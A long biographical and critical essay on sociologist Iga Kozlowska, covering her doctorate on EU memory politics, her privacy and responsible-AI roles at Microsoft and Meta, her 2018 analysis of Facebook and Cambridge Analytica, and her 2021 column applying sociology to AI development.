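# Iga Kozlowska: From Sociology to Responsible AI at Microsoft and Meta

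## Her career from sociology to Microsoft and Meta

Iga Kozlowska (in Polish, Kozłowska) is a sociologist who has worked on privacy and artificial intelligence at Microsoft and, from 2022, at Meta. She completed her doctorate at Northwestern University in 2017 with a qualitative study of how activists carry memories of communism across European borders. Technologists build most AI systems, and social scientists usually assess the effects afterwards, a practice that Kozlowska, Than and Gupta (2021), in *The Sociology of AI Ethics (Column Introduction)*, wanted to change. Her career is of interest because she went to work inside the companies, where a sociologist might influence a product before it ships, though how much influence she had is much harder to establish.

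This kind of work is called responsible AI, which means finding and reducing the harms that an organisation's own AI systems may do to people and society. Microsoft presents weighing potential benefits and harms as a way to make better AI. Some of the work overlaps with privacy, which in Europe is governed mainly by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and it also binds American companies when they offer goods or services to people in the EU. Kozlowska and her co-authors also describe AI as a set of sociotechnical systems, meaning technologies considered together with the people, institutions and habits that shape them and are shaped by them. For a program that ranks job applicants, the system would include the recruiters who read the ranking and the applicants who rewrite their CVs to suit it.

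### The doctorate

Northwestern University's sociology department lists Kozlowska's dissertation, *Memory Entrepreneurs and the "Invisible Iron Curtain": Transnationalizing Historical Memories*, under 2017 in its *Dissertations* list. "Memory entrepreneurs" are people who publicly promote their own interpretation of the past and try to persuade others to accept it. Kozlowska (2017) asked why some of them get their version of history accepted at the European level while others fail.

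Kozlowska's case study was the memory of communism in the European Union. Official remembrance there had centred on the Holocaust, and after the 2004 enlargement politicians and activists from Central and Eastern Europe pressed for recognition of communist crimes as well. The European Parliament passed a resolution on totalitarianism in 2009, but in 2010 the European Commission rejected their call for a Europe-wide ban on denying communist crimes. Kozlowska compared two organisations active in the campaign, the Prague-based Platform of European Memory and Conscience and the Warsaw-based European Network Remembrance and Solidarity. The Platform, as she describes it, treated communism as evil in all times and places, divided the debate into "us" and "them", and sought criminal penalties, an approach she called "victimhood regionalism". The Network accepted that communism had differed from country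 to country and sought dialogue with people who remembered it differently, which she called "reconciliatory regionalism".

The Network did better because, she argues, its way of communicating suited the EU's rules of debate. She named those rules the "dialogic imperative", the expectation that remembrance should be open and include many voices. In her account, the spread of a memory depends less on its content than on how its advocates communicate it.

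The evidence for that is suggestive but not strong enough to settle the matter. The Network won two EU project grants, but the Platform's first two projects also received EU money, with a Czech institute as the formal applicant. The Network's largest success, an operating grant of 200,000 euros, fell through at the last minute because public organisations were not eligible. Another obvious explanation is that the Platform asked for more, since changing criminal law is harder than passing a commemorative resolution. Kozlowska concedes that criminalisation was a big challenge but replies that it may be just as hard to get Western Europeans to take part in commemorations that mean little to them. She may be right, but the two organisations differed in both aims and manner, so it is difficult to separate the effect of tone from the effect of ambition.

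She brought the methods of this research with her into technology. She analysed European institutional documents from 2000 onwards. She also spent about eight months as a participant observer, at the Platform from June to August 2014 and at the Network from September 2015 to February 2016, helping with both organisations' daily work in return for access. She held 30 semi-structured interviews with Members of the European Parliament and political advisers, mostly in Brussels. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares themes but lets the respondent's answers guide the conversation. She read the transcripts twice, first marking whatever seemed useful and then grouping the marked passages into broader concepts. Because she chose politicians already involved in memory policy, the interviews can show how such people reason about the past but not how common a given view was in the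 Parliament.

Her later biographies describe the project more loosely. In her 2021 author note, its subject is how collective memories of communism have shaped European integration and cultural identity. That description fits the field, but much of her argument is instead about how the EU's rules of debate affected what happened to those memories.

### Brussels and the GDPR

Fulbright, the American government's international academic exchange programme, paid for part of her doctoral research. According to *Iga Kozłowska*, a short profile by the Fulbright Program in Poland, she did the Fulbright-funded research in 2015–16 and witnessed discussions of the GDPR while in Brussels for it, an experience that "kindled her career at the intersection of tech and society".

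The dates do not quite match. Kozlowska dates her Brussels interviews to February through April 2015. From September 2015 to February 2016, the period that best matches a 2015–16 grant, she did fieldwork in Warsaw. She thanks Fulbright for funding but does not say which part of her research it covered. She may have returned to Brussels during the grant, or the profile may have combined two stays. Either way, the story is broadly plausible because legislators were still working on the GDPR throughout this period, and the EU did not adopt it until April 2016.

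Her research did not cover data protection. The six themes in her interview guide all concerned remembrance, the memory of communism or EU policy on the past. So she came across the GDPR incidentally, while studying a different debate. There is no record of which GDPR discussions she saw or whether she took part in them.

### Microsoft

At Microsoft, according to the Fulbright Program in Poland, Kozlowska worked on AI governance and privacy, preparing the Marketing and Consumer Business division to comply with the GDPR. The law requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases delete the data it holds on them. These are substantial requirements for a marketing division, which depends on customer data. It is unknown which of them she worked on. It is also unclear when she started the job. The Fulbright profile, which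 was in use in April 2024, credits her with seven years in the technology industry, which suggests she entered it in about 2017, the year of her doctorate. In 2018 she published an article about privacy that discussed Facebook and Cambridge Analytica.

Kozlowska was on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team by 19 January 2021, when she and her colleagues introduced their column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit founded in 2018 that publishes summaries and commentary on AI ethics. They described her work as "guiding responsible AI innovation". Her author notes also list her on the team in the tenth part of the series, her *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed*, and in the eleventh, a summary on race and digital society.

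In March 2023, when Microsoft closed the team, the technology newsletter Platformer published the fullest public account of it, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Drawing on current and former employees, the article reported that a separate body, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's rules and principles. The Ethics & Society team helped product designers apply them, because designers would read the principles and not know how they applied, according to one former employee. Where no rules existed, the team wrote some. It also devised a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause, and published it as part of a larger toolkit. At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

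In 2022, Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions using a model from OpenAI. Testers found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team warned in a memo of harm to artists and to Microsoft's reputation, though nothing connects Kozlowska with the memo. Researchers at the company proposed, among other things, blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without that block. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true, so it is unclear how much the warning changed.

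In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the staff in a recorded meeting that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. He assured them that the team was evolving and would not disappear, and that more of the work would move into individual product groups. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

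Other outlets repeated the story but add little independent confirmation. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, credits Platformer. *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, in Popular Science, credits The Verge and gives the same fall from 30 members to seven. Microsoft's own statement is better confirmation. In it, the company did not dispute the closure and thanked the team, in the past tense, for its "trailblazing work". It added that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, in the product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on the risks of AI, so the Popular Science headline is misleading if read to mean that all such work had ended. Microsoft had closed the group whose particular job was to apply principles in design, and employees thought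 that this left a gap.

Kozlowska had been at Meta since 2022, so she was not among those dismissed in March 2023. It is not publicly known whether she left Microsoft before or after the October 2022 reorganisation, or whether she was still on the team when she left, so there is no basis for treating her move as a response to the cuts.

### Meta

The Fulbright profile lists her title at Meta as program manager and her field as responsible AI. The title is common in technology companies and does not show which products or policies she worked on.

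The profile also lists three professional certifications. Two are Certified Information Privacy Professional credentials from the International Association of Privacy Professionals: the CIPP/US, which covers American privacy law, and the CIPP/E, which covers European data protection law, including the GDPR. The third, the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), comes from the security association ISC2 and certifies knowledge and experience of information security, from managing risk to protecting networks and software. All three are credentials in law or security rather than AI or ethics, and they fit the GDPR work more closely than anything in the dissertation does.

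The profile is undated, but the same text appears in the programme for *Ethical, Smart and Safe*, a conference the Fulbright Program in Poland held in Warsaw on 11–12 April 2024. Kozlowska spoke on its panel about automated decisions in fields such as criminal justice, healthcare and education. The organisers asked the panel, among other things, whether the secrecy of commercial systems undermines fairness, and whether outside audits and regulation could make companies more accountable. Her answers are not recorded in the Fulbright Program's report on the event, which drew about 120 participants, because the report summarises the panels' themes without attributing views to any panellist. Searches for her name found no later talk or job, so it is uncertain whether she is still at Meta.

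### Gaps in the record

This account of her time at Microsoft draws on two biographies written for different readers. The Montreal institute's biography, for a column on AI ethics, describes her as a sociologist on the Ethics & Society team and does not mention the GDPR. Fulbright was interested in what its grant had led to, so its biography presents her as a privacy and governance specialist whose career began in Brussels, without naming the team.

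The two versions are compatible. The simplest reading is that she worked first on the GDPR, which companies had to be ready for by May 2018, and joined the Ethics & Society team later. But the duties may have overlapped, since the Fulbright text lists AI governance, privacy and GDPR preparation in a single sentence, as if they were one job, and neither biography gives the year she started at Microsoft or changed roles there.

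Neither biography names a product she worked on or a decision she influenced. The history of the Ethics & Society team shows what kind of group she belonged to in 2021, and that the company sometimes did not fully take its members' advice. It doesn't show what she did there, because the team's 30 people had backgrounds ranging from engineering to philosophy and did not all do the same job. Her views are better documented than her work because she published them.

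## Her 2018 analysis of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Kozlowska's earliest known article on technology, *Facebook and Data Privacy in the Age of Cambridge Analytica*, is about the political consultancy that obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies published it on 30 April 2018, about six weeks after the story broke and less than a month before the GDPR took effect. Kozlowska (2018) argued that Facebook had broken its users' trust even though it had not technically suffered a data breach.

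### The facts as she gives them

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, released a personality quiz app on Facebook called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people downloaded it. The app collected their profile information and activity, such as what they had "liked", along with data on any of their friends whose settings allowed it. This gave Kogan data on about 87 million people.

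Kogan passed the data to Strategic Communication Laboratories, which owned Cambridge Analytica. Cambridge Analytica used such data to estimate voters' personality traits and target messages for conservative campaigns in the 2016 American election, including Donald Trump's. Kozlowska identifies the transfer as the violation, because Facebook let developers collect friends' data but its terms forbade them to pass it to data brokers or advertising businesses.

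Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015. It removed the app and had Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data. It told neither the affected users nor the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that oversees consumer privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later told Congress that the company had considered the "case closed". But copies survived, as the Guardian and the New York Times reported on 17 March 2018. Within three days of the reports, Facebook lost nearly $50 billion of its market value.

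Larger data thefts had caused less anger. Kozlowska mentions the attacks on Yahoo (500 million accounts) and the credit agency Equifax (143 million). She thinks people reacted differently this time because of what the data was used for. They were used to bothersome adverts and stolen card numbers, but nobody who took a personality quiz expected it to serve a presidential campaign. She does not ask whether the targeting changed any votes, but her argument doesn't depend on that, because users could object to the use of their data either way. She once calls the data "illegally harvested", which goes further than her own account that Kogan broke Facebook's terms, and only when he passed the data on.

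### A breach of trust

Facebook first denied that there had been a data breach. Its deputy general counsel, Paul Grewal, wrote that people had knowingly given Kogan their information and that nobody had infiltrated a system or stolen a password. Kozlowska agreed that there had been no breach. She used the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), under which a data breach is "a compromise of security" that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of protected data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. She reasoned that nobody had penetrated Facebook's systems and that a third party had mishandled the data, against Facebook's explicit terms.

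Users still felt it was a breach, and Kozlowska thought they had good reason. Facebook's default settings did not favour privacy, and most people did not know about the controls over what friends' apps could collect because Facebook made them hard to reach. The company also depended on targeted advertising, so its business model conflicted with privacy-friendly policies. Zuckerberg called the affair a "breach of trust" within days, and Kozlowska adopted the phrase. But she warned that his apologies would mean nothing without concrete policy changes.

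Her reading of the ISO/IEC definition is open to dispute. The wording does not require anyone to penetrate a system, and Kogan's transfer was certainly a disclosure that Facebook had not authorised. The question is whether lax control over outside developers can count as a compromise of security. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, came close to saying that it can. In July 2018, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, the regulator announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum, for serious breaches of the principles of fairness and security, and it later did so.

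According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the regulator considered Kogan's processing unauthorised because he had broken Facebook's policy and his undertaking to use the data only for research. The law obliged Facebook to take suitable measures against unauthorised processing, but it had taken no steps to check what he was doing. Kozlowska had treated Kogan's rule-breaking as a reason not to call the incident a breach, whereas the regulator treated it as part of Facebook's security failure. This does not refute her, since a company can have inadequate security without suffering a breach in the ISO/IEC sense, but security and trust were harder to separate here than she allowed.

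The label also has a practical consequence that she does not discuss. She lists the GDPR's rule that companies must report data breaches within 72 hours as one of the law's merits. If the Cambridge Analytica affair was not a data breach, that rule would not have required Facebook to report it in 2015, even if the law had been in force.

### Consent and default settings

Kozlowska writes that all 87 million users had "technically" consented to the collection by not changing their privacy settings. Later she tells companies to ask whether consent is "truly freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", which is the GDPR's standard. By that standard, most of the 87 million had not consented. A person who has never heard of Kogan's app cannot have given specific and informed consent to it, and under the GDPR's preamble inactivity is not consent. Perhaps "technically" refers only to Facebook's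 own rules, since the GDPR did not yet apply. She also says at the outset that the vast majority of users had not knowingly consented. Still, her case would have been stronger had she denied that an unchanged setting is consent.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) makes even the technical version look doubtful. It alleges that Facebook gave developers data about a user's friends with only that user's permission. By default, Facebook shared every category of friends' data except religious and political views and whom they were "interested in". Friends who wanted to prevent this had to open a separate page for apps and find a setting called "Apps others use" at the bottom, and very few did. Facebook settled, so no court tried these allegations.

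Facebook's Privacy Settings page let people restrict their posts to friends but did not tell them that their friends' apps could still collect those posts. The page had once carried a warning, but Facebook removed it about four months after a 2012 FTC order that forbade the company to mislead users about their control over their data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, at least tens of millions of Americans relied on these settings. It is hard to say that users who had changed their settings to limit who saw their information consented in any sense to apps collecting it.

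The British regulator also found that from 2007 to 2014 Facebook gave developers access to personal information without sufficiently clear and informed consent, including the information of people who had never downloaded the app, Professional Security reports. In the American case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) summarised the allegations in terms close to Kozlowska's, namely that the defaults did not protect privacy and the interfaces were hard to navigate.

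Kozlowska's point about the business model is broadly right, but she gets the mechanism wrong. She says that Facebook relied on app developers' access to user data for targeted advertising, which brought in over 90% of its revenue. But Facebook could target adverts using data it held, without giving developers access to data about users' friends. It had decided to end that access by August 2013 and did so for most developers in April 2015, which Kozlowska does not mention. Its revenue in 2018 was still $55.8 billion, almost all of it from advertising.

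The conflict of interest was real, however. The government alleged that in 2013 Facebook considered cutting off developers' access to data unless they spent at least $250,000 on mobile advertising with it. More than two dozen developers also kept private access to friends' data after April 2015, in a few cases until June 2018. So money affected who received the data, although the business as a whole could do without the practice.

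### Who owns personal data

Kozlowska urges consumers to view, edit and delete the data that companies hold on them, "because after all, consumers own their data, not companies". Zuckerberg had made much the same claim to Congress that month in defence of Facebook. In an endnote, she reports that Representative Joe Kennedy III "poked holes" in the company's claim, but she doesn't consider whether his objection also applies to her own.

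It does, at least in part. Nextgov's *The Most Important Exchange of the Zuckerberg Hearing* (2018), a reprint of the Atlantic article that she cites, distinguishes what people post from what Facebook gathers or infers about them. Users could download most of what they had posted, and could delete it. But Facebook also recorded what people did on other companies' websites, through a tracking tool called the Facebook pixel, and it guessed at their interests partly from the behaviour of people with similar profiles. Users could not see the raw data behind those guesses. Zuckerberg replied that advertisers chose among options based generally on what people shared, while Facebook itself used other behaviour to decide which adverts to show to whom. Kennedy answered that he did not understand how users then owned that data. (Kozlowska's endnote has Facebook selling this extra data to advertisers,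 which is not what Zuckerberg described.)

Her advice does not depend on people owning the data. The GDPR gives people rights over data because it is about them, whoever produced it. A European can ask to see a company's inferences about them without first proving that the inferences are their property.

Kennedy also made an objection that is more serious for Kozlowska. He said changes to individual privacy did not seem sufficient when the platform itself was open to manipulation. Kozlowska mostly asks consumers to act individually, by reading privacy notices, using the controls and complaining to the FTC. But a user could have done all of this and still lost data to Kogan because a friend took a quiz.

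### Audits and stronger controls

Her advice to companies is more useful. She proposes that they give users more control over riskier uses of data and apply more safeguards to more sensitive data. The controls include explicit consent, prominent and readable notices, and default settings that favour privacy. She also wants companies to commission independent audits of the third parties they share data with, and to check through periodic audits that their own suppliers collected data properly.

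The British and American cases both support her point about audits. The British regulator found that Facebook had no system for periodically auditing apps. The US government alleged that developers generally only had to tick a box agreeing to Facebook's rules. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read the policy to see whether it complied. In 2015, Facebook again accepted written assurances, this time that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deleted the data.

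Scale is an obvious difficulty because the platform had more than 36 million third-party apps in 2012. Kozlowska's own rule suggests starting with the apps that take the most data. Facebook audited a set of apps in September 2013 and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 for each monthly user. But Facebook still left friends' data generally available to existing apps until April 2015.

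### Privacy law after 2018

Kozlowska wanted Congress to pass protections similar to the GDPR. She praised the law for expanding people's rights, making companies more accountable and allowing fines of up to 4% of global revenue. She noted that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were among the companies extending the law's standards to all their customers, though she thought Facebook had taken too long to say so.

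She was almost certainly working for Microsoft when she wrote the analysis. The Jackson School's page gives her name and notes that a Carnegie Corporation grant helped pay for the publication, but it doesn't list her employer. *Iga Kozlowska*, an undated profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes her as a privacy manager at Microsoft since 2017. Her GDPR work there ranged from people's rights over their data to supplier compliance, so her advice on audits was close to her job. Readers should have been told about the job, although she mentions Microsoft only in passing and doesn't argue on its behalf. In 2022 she joined Meta, the renamed Facebook, which she had criticised in the analysis.

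On 24 July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, more than double the GDPR maximum that Kozlowska had cited as an example. But the penalty was for violating the 2012 order, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the size of the penalty does not weaken her case for a general law.

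The settlement, which the commissioners approved three to two, partly matched her advice on third parties. It required Facebook to cut off developers who failed to certify that they followed its policies or could not justify their need for particular data. Certification is weaker than the audits she proposed, and certificates had already failed in this case. The FTC was stricter with Facebook itself, requiring the company's independent assessor to gather and test evidence rather than rely mainly on management's assurances. The agency brought separate actions against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan.

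Bambauer (2019), a law professor at the University of Arizona, reached a different conclusion about legislation than Kozlowska, advising lawmakers to proceed cautiously with new privacy laws because people disagreed about what privacy is.

As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy law. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes a recurring dispute over how far a national law should override state laws. Twenty-three states now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, written for a technology trade association that wants a single national framework. Delaware has come closest to Kozlowska's advice on third parties, with amendments that will require businesses to investigate the recipients of their personal data and document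 those investigations.

House Republicans introduced another national bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. At a hearing in June, a committee chairman presented it as an alternative to the European approach, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. For other data, people would have to opt out, as Facebook users had to in 2013. At the same hearing, Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, asked what online consent really means and admitted that he scrolls quickly through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes".

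## Bringing sociology to AI developers: the 2021 column

Kozlowska wrote her 2018 article for consumers, companies and lawmakers. Her next known publications came almost three years later and were for the people who build AI systems. On 19 January 2021 she, Nga Than and Abhishek Gupta started a column called "The Sociology of AI Ethics" on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI). They planned to summarise a piece of sociological research each week, with as little jargon as possible, and show how developers could use it.

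Than was then a doctoral candidate in sociology at the City University of New York. Gupta had founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and was also a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he sat on a responsible AI board. Two of the three worked for a large AI developer, and this time they told readers so. Gupta died in September 2024. The institute has continued, and it published its *State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 7* (2025) partly in honour of his legacy.

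### The case for sociology

The column's first claim is that AI has "a social sciences deficit". The column puts the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests it was borrowed, probably from Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, who had used it in the title of a 2019 article. Kozlowska and colleagues meant that social scientists join projects late and that technologists often build systems with data cut off from the circumstances of its collection. They wanted social scientists involved from the first idea through to maintenance. Early involvement matters because they also wanted developers to consider whether to build a given technology at all, and a company is much less likely to ask that about a product it has already launched.

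Second, they argue that designers, user researchers and privacy lawyers have already taught developers to consider the individual user, but a sociologist would also ask how a tool affects groups, institutions and whole cultures, and whether it shifts power between, say, employers and employees.

The column gives the example of a facial recognition tool that fails for a tester who is a Black woman. A developer might treat this as an isolated fault, but a sociologist would ask whether the tool fails for a whole population, and would look at race and gender together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tool fails for 20 of 100 Black women but only 2 of 100 people in each of three other groups: Black men, white women and white men. The error rate is then 11% for women and 11% for Black people, so a team that checks race and gender separately would miss the 20% rate for Black women.

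Computer scientists helped identify this problem. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), the historian Edward Higgs credits Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, among others, with pointing out that commercial systems trained on white faces handle darker-skinned faces badly, especially women's. Kozlowska and her co-authors admitted that sociology was "a little late to the party", after psychology, anthropology and computer science, because sociologists had long assumed that machines were not social beings and so fell outside their subject.

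They also conceded that developers are not solely responsible for ethical AI and that no technology can solve many old social problems. Sociology, they thought, guards against technological determinism, which they defined as the belief that technology inevitably brings progress. (The term usually covers pessimists too, who think technology inevitably makes things worse.)

### Her instalments

Kozlowska wrote at least six of the later instalments (parts 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11) between 7 February and 24 May 2021. Than wrote parts 2, 4 and 7. Part 8's author is unconfirmed. *Challenges of AI Development in Vietnam* (Than and Lam, 2021) appeared as part 12 that September, and the series seems to have ended there. The column was planned as a weekly but produced about a dozen pieces in eight months.

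MAIEI also reprinted most of her work in its State of AI Ethics reports, which are long collections of summaries and commentary. It included parts 3 and 5 in Volume 4, in April 2021, and thanked her as an external contributor. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) thanked her again in Volume 5, in July, and reprinted parts 9, 10 and 11, on impact assessments, the speed of AI development and race. The sixth piece, on data, appears in neither volume. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 6* (2022), the sociology section contained only the article on Vietnam, and Kozlowska was no longer among the contributors.

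Her pieces are research summaries, in which the writer condenses someone else's study and may add applications and opinions. Her own contribution is mostly the advice to developers that follows.

### Search rankings and "ethical work"

Kozlowska (2021) discusses *Rethinking Gaming*, Malte Ziewitz's ethnographic study of search engine optimisation consultants in the UK, who help websites rank higher in search results. Google and other search companies publish guidelines on good and bad techniques to keep the results fair and their business profitable. People who use the bad techniques are said to be "gaming the system".

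The best-known case is that of the American retailer J.C. Penney, which the New York Times exposed in 2011. As Kozlowska tells it, the company got many irrelevant pages to link to its website. Google's algorithm used links as a measure of relevance, so it moved J.C. Penney up the unpaid results just before the holiday shopping season. When Google found out, it lowered the company's ranking substantially, and fewer people visited the site.

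Ziewitz used the case to question the idea of gaming, which assumes that users are either good or bad. He concluded that people whom an algorithm scores or ranks are often in a grey area, where they must work out for themselves what is acceptable. He called this "ethical work" and considered it integral to using such systems. Neither optimisation consultants nor search companies are neutral judges of what is acceptable, since consultants have an obvious interest in the grey area being large and search companies have an equally obvious interest in presenting their own rules as the boundary of decent behaviour.

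Kozlowska turned this into questions for developers. She asks whether their product could create a new trade, as search engines created optimisation consultants, and which behaviour would be neither clearly good nor clearly bad. She asks whether trading links might be acceptable but paying for them not, and whether it matters if a struggling small business does it or a retailer the size of J.C. Penney. A team should also decide how it will detect manipulation, what penalties would be fair and how people can appeal. Her least conventional question is whether some apparent cheating is resistance by people with little power.

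In an essay in Volume 5, Gupta addressed the same problem by telling developers to make their systems hard to game, because adversaries would seek benefits "that they are not entitled to". Kozlowska's questions raise the issue of who decides what people are entitled to, but they do not remove the need for defences. Fake links are bad for someone searching for a dress whatever the retailer's motives, and Kozlowska assumes that companies will keep penalising manipulation.

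### How users imagine Facebook's algorithms

Two weeks later, Kozlowska discussed a study of people affected by algorithmic ranking. In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) examined tweets about Facebook's algorithm and interviewed 25 ordinary users who had tweeted about being dissatisfied with or confused by the news feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each person. Bucher uses "algorithmic imaginary" to mean people's ideas about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be.

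None of the participants knew how the feed worked, but it still affected them. Some disliked how Facebook seemed to categorise them, and one complained that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Others felt watched or became anxious when their posts did badly. Some found it cruel when Facebook showed them memories they did not want to see. Users also adjusted the wording, pictures and timing of their posts to suit the algorithm as they imagined it. Facebook's system then learned from the changed behaviour, so even a mistaken theory of the algorithm could influence it.

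Because these people had already complained in public, the study can show what kinds of bad experience occur but not how common they are. Kozlowska mentions how Bucher found them, but her overview still calls the emotions the algorithm produces "often negative", which a sample of complainers cannot establish. Bucher (2018) later drew on 35 interviews with social media users in *Affective Landscapes*. More recently, Low, Ehret and Hagh (2025) developed the concept in *Algorithmic imaginings and critical digital literacy on #BookTok*, a study of 57 TikTok videos about books and algorithms.

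Kozlowska (2021), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, drew four pieces of advice from the research:

- Consider the emotional effects of a product, including confusion, anxiety and damage to self-esteem, while designing it.
- Consider how users will imagine that the algorithm works, even if they are wrong. People know that a machine does not judge them but may still feel judged.
- When in doubt, give users more control.
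- Watch for feedback loops that carry the system away from its purpose, and decide in advance which signs will count as a problem.

The third is harder to follow than it sounds because, as her account of Cambridge Analytica had shown, controls do little good if people cannot find them or do not know what they govern. The fourth requires something that researchers could not yet do well. Matias and Wright (2022) wrote in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody could reliably predict or assess how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour affect each other.

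She also tells developers always to optimise directly for human well-being and not for usage figures, which can be misleading. This is a sensible warning, since someone may spend an hour on a site because it makes them anxious. But an algorithm can optimise only for something a team has measured, and Kozlowska herself says that feelings are hard to measure. She suggests focus groups, interviews, feedback channels and "responsible" A/B testing, which means showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. These methods would help a team find out that a product upsets people, but they would not produce a number for well-being to replace clicks.

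### Data as a human product

The third piece, Kozlowska (2021), in *Cold Hard Data*, deals with an earlier stage, the data developers use to build a system. It summarises *Critique and Contribute*, a 2017 paper by Gina Neff, Anissa Tanweer, Brittany Fiore-Gartland and Laura Osburn. They were participant observers in academic data science teams and used what they saw to examine four criticisms of data science from scholars in the social sciences and humanities.

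A clinic's record of missed appointments, which is not an example from the paper, can illustrate all four. Data requires interpretation, because someone has to decide whether a patient who came twenty minutes late missed the appointment. It depends on context, because a week with many missed appointments means something different if the buses were on strike. Tools and people shape it, so if the software offers only "attended" and "missed", a receptionist cannot record that the patient phoned to apologise. Collecting it also involves choices about whom to examine. If the clinic counts its patients' absences but not its own cancellations, the record will make only the patients look unreliable.

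Kozlowska argues that a model trained on the record would inherit these decisions, and that developers who think the data is neutral have no reason to look for them. The decisions do not make the record false, and she says that considering the social side of data does not make AI less scientific.

She asks data scientists to treat communication, such as explaining data to different audiences, as central to their job, alongside cleaning and analysis. She says they should document where a dataset came from and why someone collected it, and involve the people who will deal with the finished system, ideally at the design stage. Before collecting data about people, they should ask who gets counted, what choice those people have, and how much control they have over how the data represents them. Teams should also be open about the story they expect to tell with the data, and to whom.

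Kozlowska makes clear that much of this advice comes from Neff and her co-authors. She extends it from data science to AI products and points readers to practical methods, such as community juries, in which people a product may affect hear about it and give their views. The extension is plausible, but the fieldwork was in universities. A company's deadlines and trade secrets could make it much less willing to explain how it made a dataset.

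### Her questions applied to one ranking

Her method is easiest to judge on a single case, such as a hypothetical website that ranks local plumbers by star rating, reply time and number of completed jobs.

A team following "Cold Hard Data" would begin with the ratings. Customers may give a plumber three stars because the repair was expensive, even though anyone would have charged the same to work on eighty-year-old pipes. If so, the ranking puts plumbers who accept difficult jobs at a disadvantage. The team would probably learn this sooner by talking to plumbers than by studying the ratings.

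The next questions are about behaviour. If quick replies count, plumbers will send an automatic message within seconds and read the enquiry later. If ratings count, some will turn down old houses. Consultants may start selling advice on climbing the list. The team then has to sort the grey cases. Asking a happy customer for a review seems fine, and paying a stranger to invent one does not, but a ten per cent discount for any customer who leaves a review, good or bad, is harder to judge. A national chain can afford that discount more easily than a plumber who works alone. Whatever the rule, a plumber accused of breaking it needs a way to respond.

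The questions drawn from Bucher's research concern how people think the site works, which the company's data might never show. Suppose a plumber takes two weeks off and returns to find that she has dropped six places. She may conclude that the site penalizes holidays and stop taking them, even if she dropped only because two competitors had a good fortnight. A short explanation of the change, or a button to pause her listing, could prevent that.

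Plumbers at the top also benefit from a feedback loop, because they get more work, and the additional completed jobs and reviews keep them there. Customers may never see a newcomer who is just as good. The team could watch for this by tracking the share of work that goes to plumbers who joined within the past year.

### From questions to decisions

With this exercise, a team can find several problems that an accuracy test would miss, with little effort and before writing much code. The team must still work out what to do about them, including whether to publish the exact formula. Kozlowska recommends as much transparency as possible in the piece on Facebook, and publishing the formula would reassure the plumber back from her holiday. But it would also make manipulation easier, and in the piece on search engines she asks how a team will catch manipulation. Moving newcomers up the list would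 be fairer to them but might send customers to untested plumbers, and her questions don't indicate how far to go.

Kozlowska would probably accept this. She wrote that there are "no easy answers or one-size-fits-all solutions", and a threshold that suits plumbers may be wrong for surgeons. Still, a developer has to put some number into the program, and leaving the formula unchanged is also a choice.

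Gupta's essays in Volume 5 offer something closer to a procedure. He told teams to list their trade-offs, check them against the project's goals and look for designs that avoid the conflict. His example was LinkedIn, which had asked users to recommend jobs to their contacts and so needed to collect less data about them. In his procedure, teams then set thresholds for acceptable behaviour, monitor them and attach a remedy to each trade-off. The plumbing site, for example, might reserve places on its first page for newcomers if they get less than a tenth of the work for a month. This is more usable than a question, although the procedure gives no reason for choosing a tenth rather than a fifth. The two approaches work best together, because a team has to notice a problem before it can set a threshold for it.

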